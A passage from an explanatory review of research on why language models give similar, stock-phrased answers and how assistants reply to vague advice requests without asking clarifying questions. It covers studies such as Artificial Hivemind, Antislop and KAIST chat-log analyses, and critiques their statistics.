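Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, using answers from 43 models that the original team had shared. For 50 questions, they grouped the answers with a clustering algorithm and compared answers from different groups. Of these pairs, 32% scored above 0.8. For another measurement, on 15 questions, the model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per question and labelled the main idea of each. Of the pairs with different main ideas, 20% scored above 0.8.

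This makes the 79% figure less striking but doesn't fully account for it. The figure is based on averages over whole sets of answers, and a set of 50 different ideas would probably average closer to 0.7 than to 0.8. An average above 0.8 suggests some repetition, but it could come from 50 rewordings of one idea or from one dominant idea and several rarer ones.

The stricter comparison may also understate how similar the answers are. It uses only model answers, so if models share a style that people don't use, that style raises the baseline too.

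### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. They did this for 750 new answers from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and for 2,150 answers from the original team's 43 models. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%:

| Time is compared to | New answers | Original team's answers |
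|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The supposed second cluster hardly exists in the original team's answers. Those answers were repetitive, but they centred on one metaphor, with many rare alternatives such as a glacier, a candle or a calligrapher. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that models that already produce alternatives may not need retraining to produce them more often. In the new answers, however, the rare metaphors came largely from five models that often offered several metaphors in a single reply.

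The two clusters came from a plot that compressed the embeddings into two dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the same kind of plot from their own data, it kept only 25% to 41% of the variation. Of the twelve topics they tried, including love, travel and food, time produced the most similar answers within a model, so it was an extreme example.

The count of eight models is hard to interpret. If answers didn't depend on which model wrote them, 50 answers chosen at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is between that figure and the minimum of one, and the study doesn't estimate the count for 25 truly varied writers.

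### What the revision changed

*Artificial Hivemind* softened several claims in its October 2026 revision. The caption of a two-dimensional picture now refers to "two visually prominent regions", although the main text still mentions two primary visual clusters. The revision also states that answers to different questions are included only to show the scale of the scores, not as a matched baseline. It softens the conclusion from the min-p test, as noted earlier, and leaves the causes of the similarity open.

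The reanalysis supported both the original similarity scores and the dominance of the river metaphor. Each model's answers to the same metaphor request had an average similarity of 0.805. Most of the models were newer and the questions were different, but this result gives no sign that newer models repeat themselves less.

Neither study can show whether models are more repetitive than people, because neither has a usable set of human answers to the same questions. For example, people have compared time to a river since the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and perhaps most people would make the same comparison today.

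### A comparison with people

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on a different set of questions. They took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers from different people, from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They then had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times, with the same sampling settings as *Artificial Hivemind*.

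| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| The same model twice | 0.857 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every one of the 13 languages except Basque. Judging by the table, switching to another model also seems to add more variety than asking the same one again.

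Length may explain some of the difference between models and people, because the models' answers were about four times as long. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between people and a single model barely changed on two other similarity measures, but they didn't repeat this check for pairs of different models. Style may also contribute, since volunteers vary in tone, effort and layout, while assistants tend to share a polished format.

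Even so, this is better evidence than the *Artificial Hivemind* scores for the claim that models converge more than people do, because it compares the two directly. Three human answers per prompt are enough for an average over 390 prompts, but too few to estimate how many people would choose the river.

The gap was generally larger in languages that a model could translate into more accurately. This is only a correlation, but if better language skills do reduce variety, the problem may grow as models improve in more languages.

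### Repeated sentence patterns

Answers can also be alike in grammar. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for sequences that recurred across many texts. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template (article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun), although the only word they have in common is "a".

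When OLMo-7B Instruct summarised film reviews, about 97% of its summaries contained at least one recurring six-word template. Changing the temperature and top-p made almost no difference, with the share staying between 95.8% and 97.8%. The highest temperature tested was 0.95, so the test doesn't show what higher temperatures would do.

Shaib and colleagues then searched a sample of 10 billion tokens from the model's training text for its most common grammatical sequences. About 76% of the templates in the model's writing were among them, compared with 35% of those in human writing. From the first saved checkpoint onward, the base model also predicted template phrases more easily than other phrases. This suggests the reliance on templates starts well before training on human ratings.

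A sentence can follow a template and still be specific. The invented phrase "a slow thriller about a missing accountant" follows the same template as the romantic comedy example, but it describes very few films.

### Stock phrases

Studies of stock phrases usually divide a phrase's frequency in model text by its frequency in human text. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model tested. In the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text. The phrase "heart hammered ribs", with small words such as "against" left out, was 1,192 times as frequent.

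Such large ratios depend heavily on how rarely people use the phrase. If people use a name once in a billion words, a model that uses it 86 times in a million words has a ratio of 86,000. The human figures for single words also came from general text rather than fiction, which inflates the ratios for words common in stories, such as "stammered".

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of stories that begin with the same four words. For the median model, the most common opening appeared in 2.7% to 4.4% of stories, and the highest figure for any model was 22%. At 3%, someone who asks for one story would hardly notice the repetition, but an editor who received a thousand stories from that model would see the same opening about thirty times. Telling models to avoid clichés often didn't help, and in one test it raised the share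 of the most common opening from 32.5% to 53.8%.

Well-known signs of AI writing can also go out of date. *SlopBench* (2026) scores sixteen kinds of wording, including "delve", "tapestry" and sentences of the form "not X but Y". The median model used six of these no more often than people did in any kind of text where the benchmark scored them. The "not X but Y" form was at or below the human rate in three of four kinds of text, whereas Paech and colleagues had found a similar form up to 6.3 times as often in some models' writing as in people's. The two studies used different models and texts, so the difference may not reflect a real decline. In *SlopBench*, the em dash still showed the largest gap between models and people, though the age of the human texts may explain part of it.

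Paech and colleagues also built software that removes stock phrases while a model is writing. When a phrase from a list appears, the software goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and samples again. It removed all the phrases on a list of 8,000 without lowering the rated quality of the writing. However, it cut the model's speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. A separate training method removed about 90% of the phrases with almost no loss of quality or speed.

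### People who use the same assistant

When many people use the same model, its patterns can spread to their work. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises early experiments that found this effect. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with an instruction-tuned model produced less varied essays as a group. Doshi and Hauser found that access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a model to generate ideas felt more productive, but the group's ideas became more alike.

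A writing tool can improve every story in a collection and still make the collection less varied. If ten people each have a different mediocre idea and an assistant gives them all the same good one, every story gets better but the number of ideas falls from ten to one. None of the writers would notice, because each sees only their own story.

A newer experiment suggests that the loss of variety happens mainly when the assistant supplies the ideas. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors with different kinds of AI help. The researchers fixed their main analysis in advance and measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others. The metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied ideas. When people came up with the ideas and the AI only refined them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those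 written without AI.

In the same experiment, people writing in English as a second language produced a slightly more varied set of metaphors than native English speakers did. They kept this advantage when the AI refined their ideas, but not when it supplied the ideas.

Given this result, the pharmacy technician preparing for an interview could write down a few real dispensing errors before asking the assistant to help describe one clearly. If the assistant has to invent an error, it may give other applicants the same one.

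How people use the assistant also affects how alike their essays are. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI help improved the quality of student essays but made their structure more alike, with some features affected more than others. Changing the prompt could reverse this and make the essays more varied, even with the same model.

Shared habits may extend beyond wording. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research in which assistants steered users towards viewpoints the model favoured, and other work in which AI help moved culturally distinct writing towards styles the model represents more strongly.

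Outside experiments, it is often hard to tell who used an assistant. Schaeffer and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to collect human answers to three of their prompts from paid online workers. They suspected that models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the submissions as a human baseline. Many people had apparently given the same task to AI, but this does not show that their submissions were nearly identical. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites studies in which AI help made different people's writing, including their survey answers, more alike.

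### Why different companies' models might agree

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The errors of any two of the models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper offers three conjectures about the cause: overlapping training text, similar training on human ratings and similar internal design. No study has established why models from different companies give similar answers.

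That correlation is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. The study defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The outcome is the same for every model, so it makes the errors move together. Suppose half the events happened and two forecasters picked probabilities completely at random between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors would be

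(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two forecasters with nothing in common could therefore come close to the reported figures.

There is better evidence that overlapping training text plays a part. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models from different developers the start of an assistant's reply and had them complete metaphors. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow, in 30% to 51% of answers, and language to a bridge, in 21% to 56%. They differed on nostalgia, which one most often compared to a time machine, another to a blanket and the third to a ghost.

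Assistant training can't explain this agreement, because base models haven't had that training. But Fortier and colleagues did not examine the training text directly, and a preliminary analysis found that how often a metaphor appeared in that text did not by itself predict which metaphor would dominate. Recent web text also contains answers from AI assistants, so even a base model may have learned some of their patterns.

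Developers also train models on answers from other companies' models, as they did for Olmo 3's reasoning models. This could make different companies' models more alike by spreading the same phrases, but that effect is still a conjecture. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) calls it a plausible explanation for formulas such as "a testament to the". *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) suggests it because three models all used odd phrases such as "hung in the air". *Artificial Hivemind* also mentions it as a possibility.

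Researchers could test this explanation by training copies of one base model on either human answers or answers from another company's model, then comparing each copy's answers with that model's. Any effect would probably vary across models, because Paech and colleagues found that the most overused phrases were similar within a model family but differed between families.

Human raters with similar tastes could also push companies' models towards the same answers, as the theory of typicality bias would predict. Fortier and colleagues found that preference tuning played only a small role in two model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. On the *Artificial Hivemind* questions, answers from the same model were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages increased that similarity only modestly. Each later stage also barely changed which questions produced the most similar answers,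 with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99. Since this test measured repetition within each model, ratings could still have made different companies' models more alike.

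## Chat logs: how assistants answer vague requests for advice

When people ask an assistant for advice and leave out facts that matter, the assistant usually replies without asking for them. Public collections of real conversations show this fairly clearly, but they don't show what each user needed, so they can't establish whether a fuller question would have gotten a better answer. Experiments that change the question while holding the need fixed, such as *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), are better suited to testing that.

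### Six styles of asking

The most detailed evidence on advice comes from *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026), a study from KAIST in South Korea. It covers 16,447 requests for advice, each the first message of a conversation, and the assistant's reply to each. The requests came from three public collections: WildChat; LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains conversations with 25 models on one website; and ShareChat, which contains conversations that people chose to share by public link.

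Baek and colleagues included only requests for help with a decision about the user's own situation, such as which laptop to buy. They left out health questions because assistants' safety rules affect those replies. Under 1% of the almost 1.8 million English opening messages passed the filter.

Claude Haiku 4.5 marked every phrase that stated a preference, a requirement or a fact about the user, and rated how specific each one was. It also noted features such as hedging words and alternatives mentioned by name. Factor analysis, which finds features that tend to rise and fall together, reduced 19 measurements to six dimensions. A clustering algorithm then sorted the requests into six styles. Baek and colleagues defined the styles on WildChat and applied them unchanged to the other two collections.

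The same model also read each reply, without the request, and recorded whether it gave a direct answer, whether it asked a clarifying question and how specific its recommendations were:

| Style of request | Share of requests | Direct answer | Clarifying question | Specificity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: middling on most features | 15% | 67% | 6.7% | 3.47 |
| Open: few checkable requirements | 15% | 55% | 7.4% | 3.18 |
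| Specifying: detailed requirements | 24% | 59% | 6.8% | 3.55 |
| Comparing: names brands or options | 18% | 58% | 7.4% | 3.33 |
| Long but information-poor | 11% | 19% | 8.1% | 3.33 |
| Short and openly vague | 17% | 44% | 11.9% | 2.76 |

The styles overlap. When Baek and colleagues repeated the clustering on resampled data, the new groups matched the original ones only moderately, with an average score of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

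### Long requests and openly vague ones

In one long request, a 16-year-old in India gives their age, town and type of school, then asks for a plan to rank in the top 1,000 in an engineering entrance exam. In a short, vague one, someone with ten years of experience in web development asks how to improve.

Assistants directly answered 19% of the long requests, compared with 67% of the baseline requests, and recommended an average of 0.8 options instead of 4.0. Baek and colleagues don't consider the missing options a failure, because a request that states few needs gives a model little to match. They do fault the assistants for not asking more clarifying questions, which were only slightly more common than at baseline. That difference was not statistically significant after controlling for topic, length, model and collection.

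Assistants asked clarifying questions nearly twice as often in response to openly vague requests as to baseline requests. By the study's measures, the openly vague requests were at least as poorly specified as the long ones, so Baek and colleagues conclude that assistants respond to how a request's gaps are presented as well as to their size. Still, 88% of the replies to openly vague requests contained no clarifying question.

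Long requests got shorter replies than baseline, but short, vague requests got the vaguest recommendations, so the paper's summary that long requests get "shorter, vaguer answers" needs qualifying. After adjustment, replies to long requests were about half as long as baseline replies, although the raw averages were closer, at 260 and 309 tokens. The adjusted specificity of recommendations was 0.44 points below baseline for short, vague requests and 0.16 points below for long ones.

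That comparison is incomplete, because specificity scores exist only for the 8,673 replies that recommended something, just over half of the total. Replies to long requests averaged less than one recommendation, so many of them have no score. A reply that discusses an entrance exam at length and suggests nothing may well be vague, but it isn't part of the comparison.

"Information-poor" is also a misleading name for some of these requests. The student, for example, supplied several personal facts. The style depends heavily on how many needs and facts a message states per token, so a long message can say plenty about the asker and still count as information-poor. The user may then need to make the request clearer rather than add more background.

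### Ruling out topic, length and model

Baek and colleagues used regression to compare styles while adjusting for topic, assistant model, collection and length of the request. They adjusted for these because assistants might answer long requests less directly if those requests concern harder subjects or went to weaker models. After adjustment, the odds of a direct answer to a long request were still about a quarter of the baseline odds. For openly vague requests, the odds of a clarifying question were about twice the baseline.

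The long style received fewer direct answers than the baseline style in each of seven topic groups, by 19 to 54 percentage points. Within five bands of message length, the gap was 30 to 48 points.

Among messages of 3 to 14 tokens, the shortest band in the length comparison, assistants directly answered 25% of the "long" requests and 73% of the baseline ones. This is good evidence that length alone doesn't cause the gap. The long style also includes more than rambling messages, since 143 of its 1,852 requests were no longer than a short sentence.

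Some of the requests may not have been for advice. About 42% fell into a residual topic group that includes requests to write arguments and summaries, for which "direct answer" has little meaning. Baek and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the long requests that contained a question mark. The share of direct answers barely changed, at 20%. The check is weak because a request to reply to a pasted discussion post may also contain a question mark.

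The finding about clarifying questions also varies by collection. Long requests drew no more clarifying questions than baseline requests in WildChat, but in LMSYS-Chat-1M their odds of drawing one were more than twice as high after adjustment for length.

### What counts as a direct answer

Two people, one of the researchers and a paid annotator, coded a sample of 100 replies. The sample included 25 replies to baseline requests and 30 to long ones. The share that each coder judged to be direct answers was:

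| Coder | Baseline requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 92% | 93% |
| Second annotator | 100% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40% | 20% |

Only the second annotator reproduced the gap, although Baek and colleagues write that both did. They attribute the first annotator's figures to a loose reading of the instructions. When that annotator recoded the replies under a strict rule, agreement with the model rose from about chance to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. The model also had to judge whether replies answered questions it had not seen, which is hard to do.

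The direction of the result is plausible, but the 19% figure depends on a strict definition. The human check supports two related findings better. Both annotators found that replies to long requests less often discussed checkable features, such as price or size. Each also found that none of the 25 baseline replies and about one of the 30 replies to long requests contained a clarifying question.

Baek and colleagues make no causal claim. People who write long, diffuse messages may want something different from people who write short, precise ones, and the logs contain only the messages. The study covers only English conversations and only the first exchange in each, so an assistant that answered first and asked questions later would appear not to have asked any.

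### How much people leave out

Together, the long and openly vague styles make up 28% of the KAIST requests. When Kirsten and colleagues labelled WildChat questions, they found more than 75% under-specified. The figures differ because the KAIST styles cover only requests that are vaguer than the others. A baseline-style request for "any legendary animes with good animation", for example, leaves out what the person has seen and likes. The KAIST filter probably also favoured people who state their needs openly, so 28% is better read as the share of conspicuously vague requests than as the share with something missing.

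Most of these questions don't seem open-ended in the way that "write a poem" is. In the same labels from Kirsten and colleagues, 89 of the 500 questions had unlimited valid answers, and 288 had several but a countable number.

Users supply some of the missing facts later in the conversation. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues collected 11,000 conversations about health from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for *What's Up, Doc?* (2025). The users' messages averaged only 24 tokens. One person asked how to lower a laboratory value and mentioned only afterwards that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. The paper doesn't report how often users added facts late, but 55% of the conversations had a single user message, so those users never supplied what they had left out.

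Users also spend many of their later messages correcting the assistant. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that 26.5% of user messages in longer WildChat conversations repeated a request with feedback on the previous attempt, while only about 1% were positive feedback. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found concrete feedback on an earlier reply in 30.5% of user messages. Some of these corrections happen because people change their minds or models make mistakes, not because information was missing. The figures also exclude users who accepted the first answer or gave up after it.

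### How rarely assistants ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measures how people and assistants reach a shared understanding. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn in conversations from WildChat, Microsoft's Bing Chat and MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant. The model's labels were reasonably accurate on a small set of conversations that the researchers had labelled themselves.

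The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified in 6% of theirs. The paper's summary, that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, compares assistants with the people they were serving. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of turns, so the comparison doesn't show that a person in the assistant's role would clarify more often.

The difference is clearer for follow-ups, which ask for something more without signalling a misunderstanding. Chatbot users made about 16 times as many follow-ups as the chatbots did. In MultiWOZ, where the assistants were human, users made only 1.7 times as many as the assistants. Part of this contrast comes from the tasks, since an assistant has to ask for dates to book a hotel, while a chatbot can always write something without asking.

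Shaikh and colleagues found that chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. A chatbot that doesn't know who is asking can cover several possible needs in one reply, but the user then has to find the part that applies. Chatbot users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% of user turns in MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations between people.

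Users who had trouble at the start also tended to keep having it. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening messages reworded or corrected an earlier request, and the next message then had a 30% chance of doing the same.

Shaikh and colleagues selected 1,740 opening messages from WildChat and compared models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a held-out portion. When the selection method predicted that a question would help, these models asked a suitable one about 2% of the time. The method relied on a prediction model that was only modestly better than chance on WildChat as a whole, but the researchers kept the cases where it was both correct and most confident.

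Counting questions can also overstate how much information assistants seek. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions that assistants asked users in four public collections. In WildChat, two of the largest groups were requests for context, which fill gaps, and questions that only keep the conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?" In each collection, between 17% and 28% of questions invited users to explore reasons, assumptions or alternatives.

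### Evidence on newer assistants

Most of these replies are old by the field's standards. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes replies from early models such as Vicuna. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that the latest WildChat release ends in July 2025 and ShareChat in October 2025. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) kept WildChat's questions but discarded its replies because outdated models had written them.

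ShareChat is the most recent of the three collections but also the most selective, since people chose to share each conversation. The long style makes up only 2% to 7% of its advice requests, compared with 16% in WildChat. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a model to judge whether assistants fully met each of the user's intentions. The share of intentions judged fully met ranged from 67% for Perplexity to 88% for Claude. A generic answer can pass that test, because advice to research the company and arrive early does tell someone how to prepare for an interview.

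Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Users built on earlier replies to refine the work in 85.7% of them, but told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30%. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so 85.7% is far too high for users in general. Anthropic did not measure whether Claude asked users anything.

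Tests with artificial requests fill part of that gap. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) removed details from requests, and two people judged that at least 96% of a sample needed a clarifying question. Qwen3.5-27B, a recent open model, asked one about 2% of the time when not instructed to.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests models that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model did so in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions that the models asked, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. Developers who train models to ask questions therefore need to reward questions about missing information, not just a larger number of questions.

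### Health advice that would suit someone else

Health conversations show how general advice can do harm. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories. The histories run to February 2026 and contain 202,590 conversations, of which 15,555 were about health.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7 based on the conversation alone. In 5,657 conversations, the user had revealed relevant facts in earlier chats, such as an illness or a medicine they took, and the model rated these replies again with a profile built from those facts. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were then rated high-risk, with a score of 3 or less.

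Risk ratings changed most for fitness advice. Judged from the conversation alone, 28% to 38% of fitness conversations were high-risk, depending on the country, compared with 55% to 68% when judged with the profile. Heavy lifting is reasonable advice for most healthy adults but can injure someone who has recently had surgery.

The ratings measure risk, not specificity, and no clinician checked them. A model that receives a list of someone's illnesses may also flag more problems. But the profile raised the score in 12% to 14% of conversations and lowered it in 34% to 41%. The people with useful profiles also had riskier conversations, so the results don't apply to all health advice.

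Newer models were not consistently safer. When the judge saw only the conversation, the high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't isolate the reason, but suggest that newer models may refuse less and answer more.

In the high-risk cases they read, the user had usually already disclosed the crucial fact, either in the same conversation or in an earlier one. ChatGPT would not always have had access to the earlier chats, particularly in the first years of the data. When it did, it needed only to apply what the user had already told it, without asking a clarifying question.

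## Experiments that remove or add detail in the question

In experiments that hold the user's need constant and change only the question, removing the question's scope or precise terms harms answers most. Adding relevant facts often helps, but irrelevant facts and long lists of instructions can make an answer worse.

### Taking detail out of research questions

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tests deep research agents, which are systems that run a series of searches and then write a long report with citations. To learn what people leave out, the team asked three junior researchers to put questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks. They reworded each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question contained new information:

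| Missing at first | What it covers | Share of the 176 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Time, place, population or field | 45% |
| Terminology | Exact technical terms and names | 37% |
| Preferences | Criteria, comparisons or format wanted in the answer | 33% |

About a fifth of the first questions lacked more than one kind of detail. These percentages reflect the habits of just three people and may not apply more widely, but the main experiment relies only on the categories.

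For that experiment, the team took research questions from three benchmarks (standard test sets) and had GPT-5.4 mini remove one of three kinds of detail, or all three. Two of the researchers checked the rewritten versions. One original question is about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. The version without scope leaves out the operation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every answer by how well it met the needs in the original question, even when the agent had received only a vaguer version.

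On one benchmark, ResearchQA, the average scores were as follows, where 1 is perfect:

| Agent | Complete question | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Terms made vague | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The columns cover different sets of questions because a preference can be removed only from a question that includes one, and only 27 of the ResearchQA questions do. The team's statistical tests are therefore a better guide than the gaps between columns, since they compare each altered question with its own complete version. Across three agents and three benchmarks, removing everything lowered scores significantly in all nine comparisons, removing scope and making terms vague each did so in seven, and removing preferences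 did so in four.

Small samples could explain part of why removing preferences had a weaker effect, but probably not all of it. On DeepResearch Bench, more questions stated preferences (58) than contained technical terms (45). Yet removing the preferences lowered average scores by less than 0.02, while making the terms vague lowered them by 0.07 to 0.10. But the scores mainly reflect how well an answer covers its subject, so they may not capture a reader's annoyance at getting an essay instead of a table.

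On the third benchmark, ScholarQA-Bench, losing one kind of detail usually made no significant difference. Losing all three cut scores by 26% to 53%.

The losses vary because a detail matters most when nothing else in the question implies it. When the team removed the tonsil operation from the question about tranexamic acid, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When the team replaced the name of a worm-trapping species with "a fungus", the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But in a question about purifying biogas, the team replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The agent had worked out both materials from the rest of the question.

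### Well-cited answers to a different question

Vague questions did not make the citations significantly less accurate. With complete questions, 71% of the documents that GPT-5.4 cited supported the claims attached to them, compared with 69% when all three kinds of detail were removed. DR Tulu's figure stayed at about 50%. Checking the citations would therefore not have revealed that the report answered the wrong question.

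The agents' searches help explain this. When all three kinds of detail were removed from a question, the agents switched more often between different aspects of the topic and narrowed their searches less often. They found more new documents but did not use them more when choosing what to search for next. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch even took a smaller share of their new search terms from documents they had already found.

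A larger share of the words in their searches also came from outside the user's question, earlier searches and retrieved documents. The team attributes these words to what the models learned in training. Part of the increase is automatic, because a shorter question offers fewer words to copy. But the increase also fits the drop in scores, since an agent that doesn't know about the tonsil operation has to guess a setting unless it asks, and these agents rarely asked.

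The team also suggests that stronger research agents are more sensitive to missing detail, because agents with higher scores on complete questions generally lost more points. The results support this only weakly. On ResearchQA, all three agents lost 60% to 65% of their scores. On ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored highest on complete questions and lost the least.

### Rewriting vague questions

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) tested whether adding missing detail to questions raises models' scores on four benchmarks of factual questions. A model labelled 16% to 53% of the questions as under-specified, depending on the benchmark. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote those questions, and each answered the other's versions.

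On questions people typed into a search engine, GPT-4o's score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. On FRAMES, a benchmark of harder questions, it rose from 24.4% to 41.6%. Gemini's scores rose by 9 to 11 points on three benchmarks and fell slightly on TriviaQA, whose quiz questions usually contain enough information already.

These gains are an upper limit, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because the rewriting models saw the correct answers. Only the asker can reliably supply some of the detail these models added. For example, the rewritten version of the question that gives the paper its title asks which club in the English Premier League had the highest revenue. In England, the Championship is the division below the Premier League, so a rewriter without the answer might well have picked the wrong league.

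Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, used 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. GPT-5.1 wrote explicit versions of the questions, and three people checked them against the pictures. For example, one person posted a photograph of a ceiling and asked, in effect, "How do I remove this?" In the explicit version, the question is how to take out the metal fitting left after removing a white ceiling hook.

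The explicit questions raised the scores of six models by 8 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5 improved from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Some of this gain comes from the explicit questions also naming what the picture shows, which may be why the small models benefited most.

Web search didn't fully make up for vague questions. It raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by 7.6 points, but that was still about two points below the model's score on the explicit questions without search. Someone has to identify the object as a ceiling fitting before a search engine can find instructions for removing it.

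Automatic rewriting may also help when the rewriter doesn't know the answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work by Sarkar and colleagues in which a system improved responses by rewriting users' instructions to add missing details.

### Context changes which model's answer people prefer

Most of these questions have checkable answers. For requests that depend more on the asker, Malaviya and colleagues added context as questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might include the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". For help with a pumpkin pie, it might cover dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available.

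They built the context in three steps:

1. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote up to ten questions for each query, with several possible answers to each question.
2. The same three models voted on every question, and the researchers kept only those that all three considered important.
3. GPT-4o picked one answer to each question, so that together the answers described a consistent situation.

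People who checked a sample of 154 queries considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic.

The researchers then had pairs of models answer the same queries and asked judges which answer was better. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the human judges' majority verdicts were:

| Who saw the context | GPT-4o better | Gemini 1.5 Flash better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
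| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| Models and judges | 53% | 33% | 14% |

GPT-4o moved ahead only once the models themselves had the context, which suggests that it made better use of the details. Each row is based on fewer than 100 queries, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, models acting as judges found the same reversal on a much larger set of queries, with GPT-4o's share rising from 39% to 68%. The human judges also reversed the order of a second pair of models, but they preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 405B in all three settings. All of these models date from 2024, but the results still matter for choosing a model, because the one that writes the best answer to a vague question may not write the best answer to a detailed one.

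When judges had context, the share of their reasons that were about style, length or tone also fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and more were about relevance and correctness. A judge who doesn't know what the asker needs can assess little besides how an answer reads.

### Who already gets a suitable answer

The earlier finding that default answers tend to suit people in rich Western settings came from the same method. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer queries without context, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people, such as beginners and experts, or teenagers and pensioners. The answers also suited young and middle-aged adults better than other age groups, and people with a basic understanding of the subject better than experts.

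Human ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is the least secure.

If the defaults do favour some people, others have more to gain from describing their circumstances. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found this pattern when it added personal facts to questions about health and money. The safety of the advice rose from 3 to almost 4 on a seven-point scale for people in highly vulnerable circumstances, while the safety of health advice stayed at about 5 for people at low risk. The results did not differ significantly between facts that professionals considered most relevant and facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, so people may not need expert knowledge to pick useful facts.

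A model may still handle a fact poorly when the question states it. When Malaviya and colleagues gave GPT-4o one fact about each asker, its answers suited some people better than others. The fit varied most with the length and level of detail that people wanted, and with their age and gender.

### Adding facts about the asker

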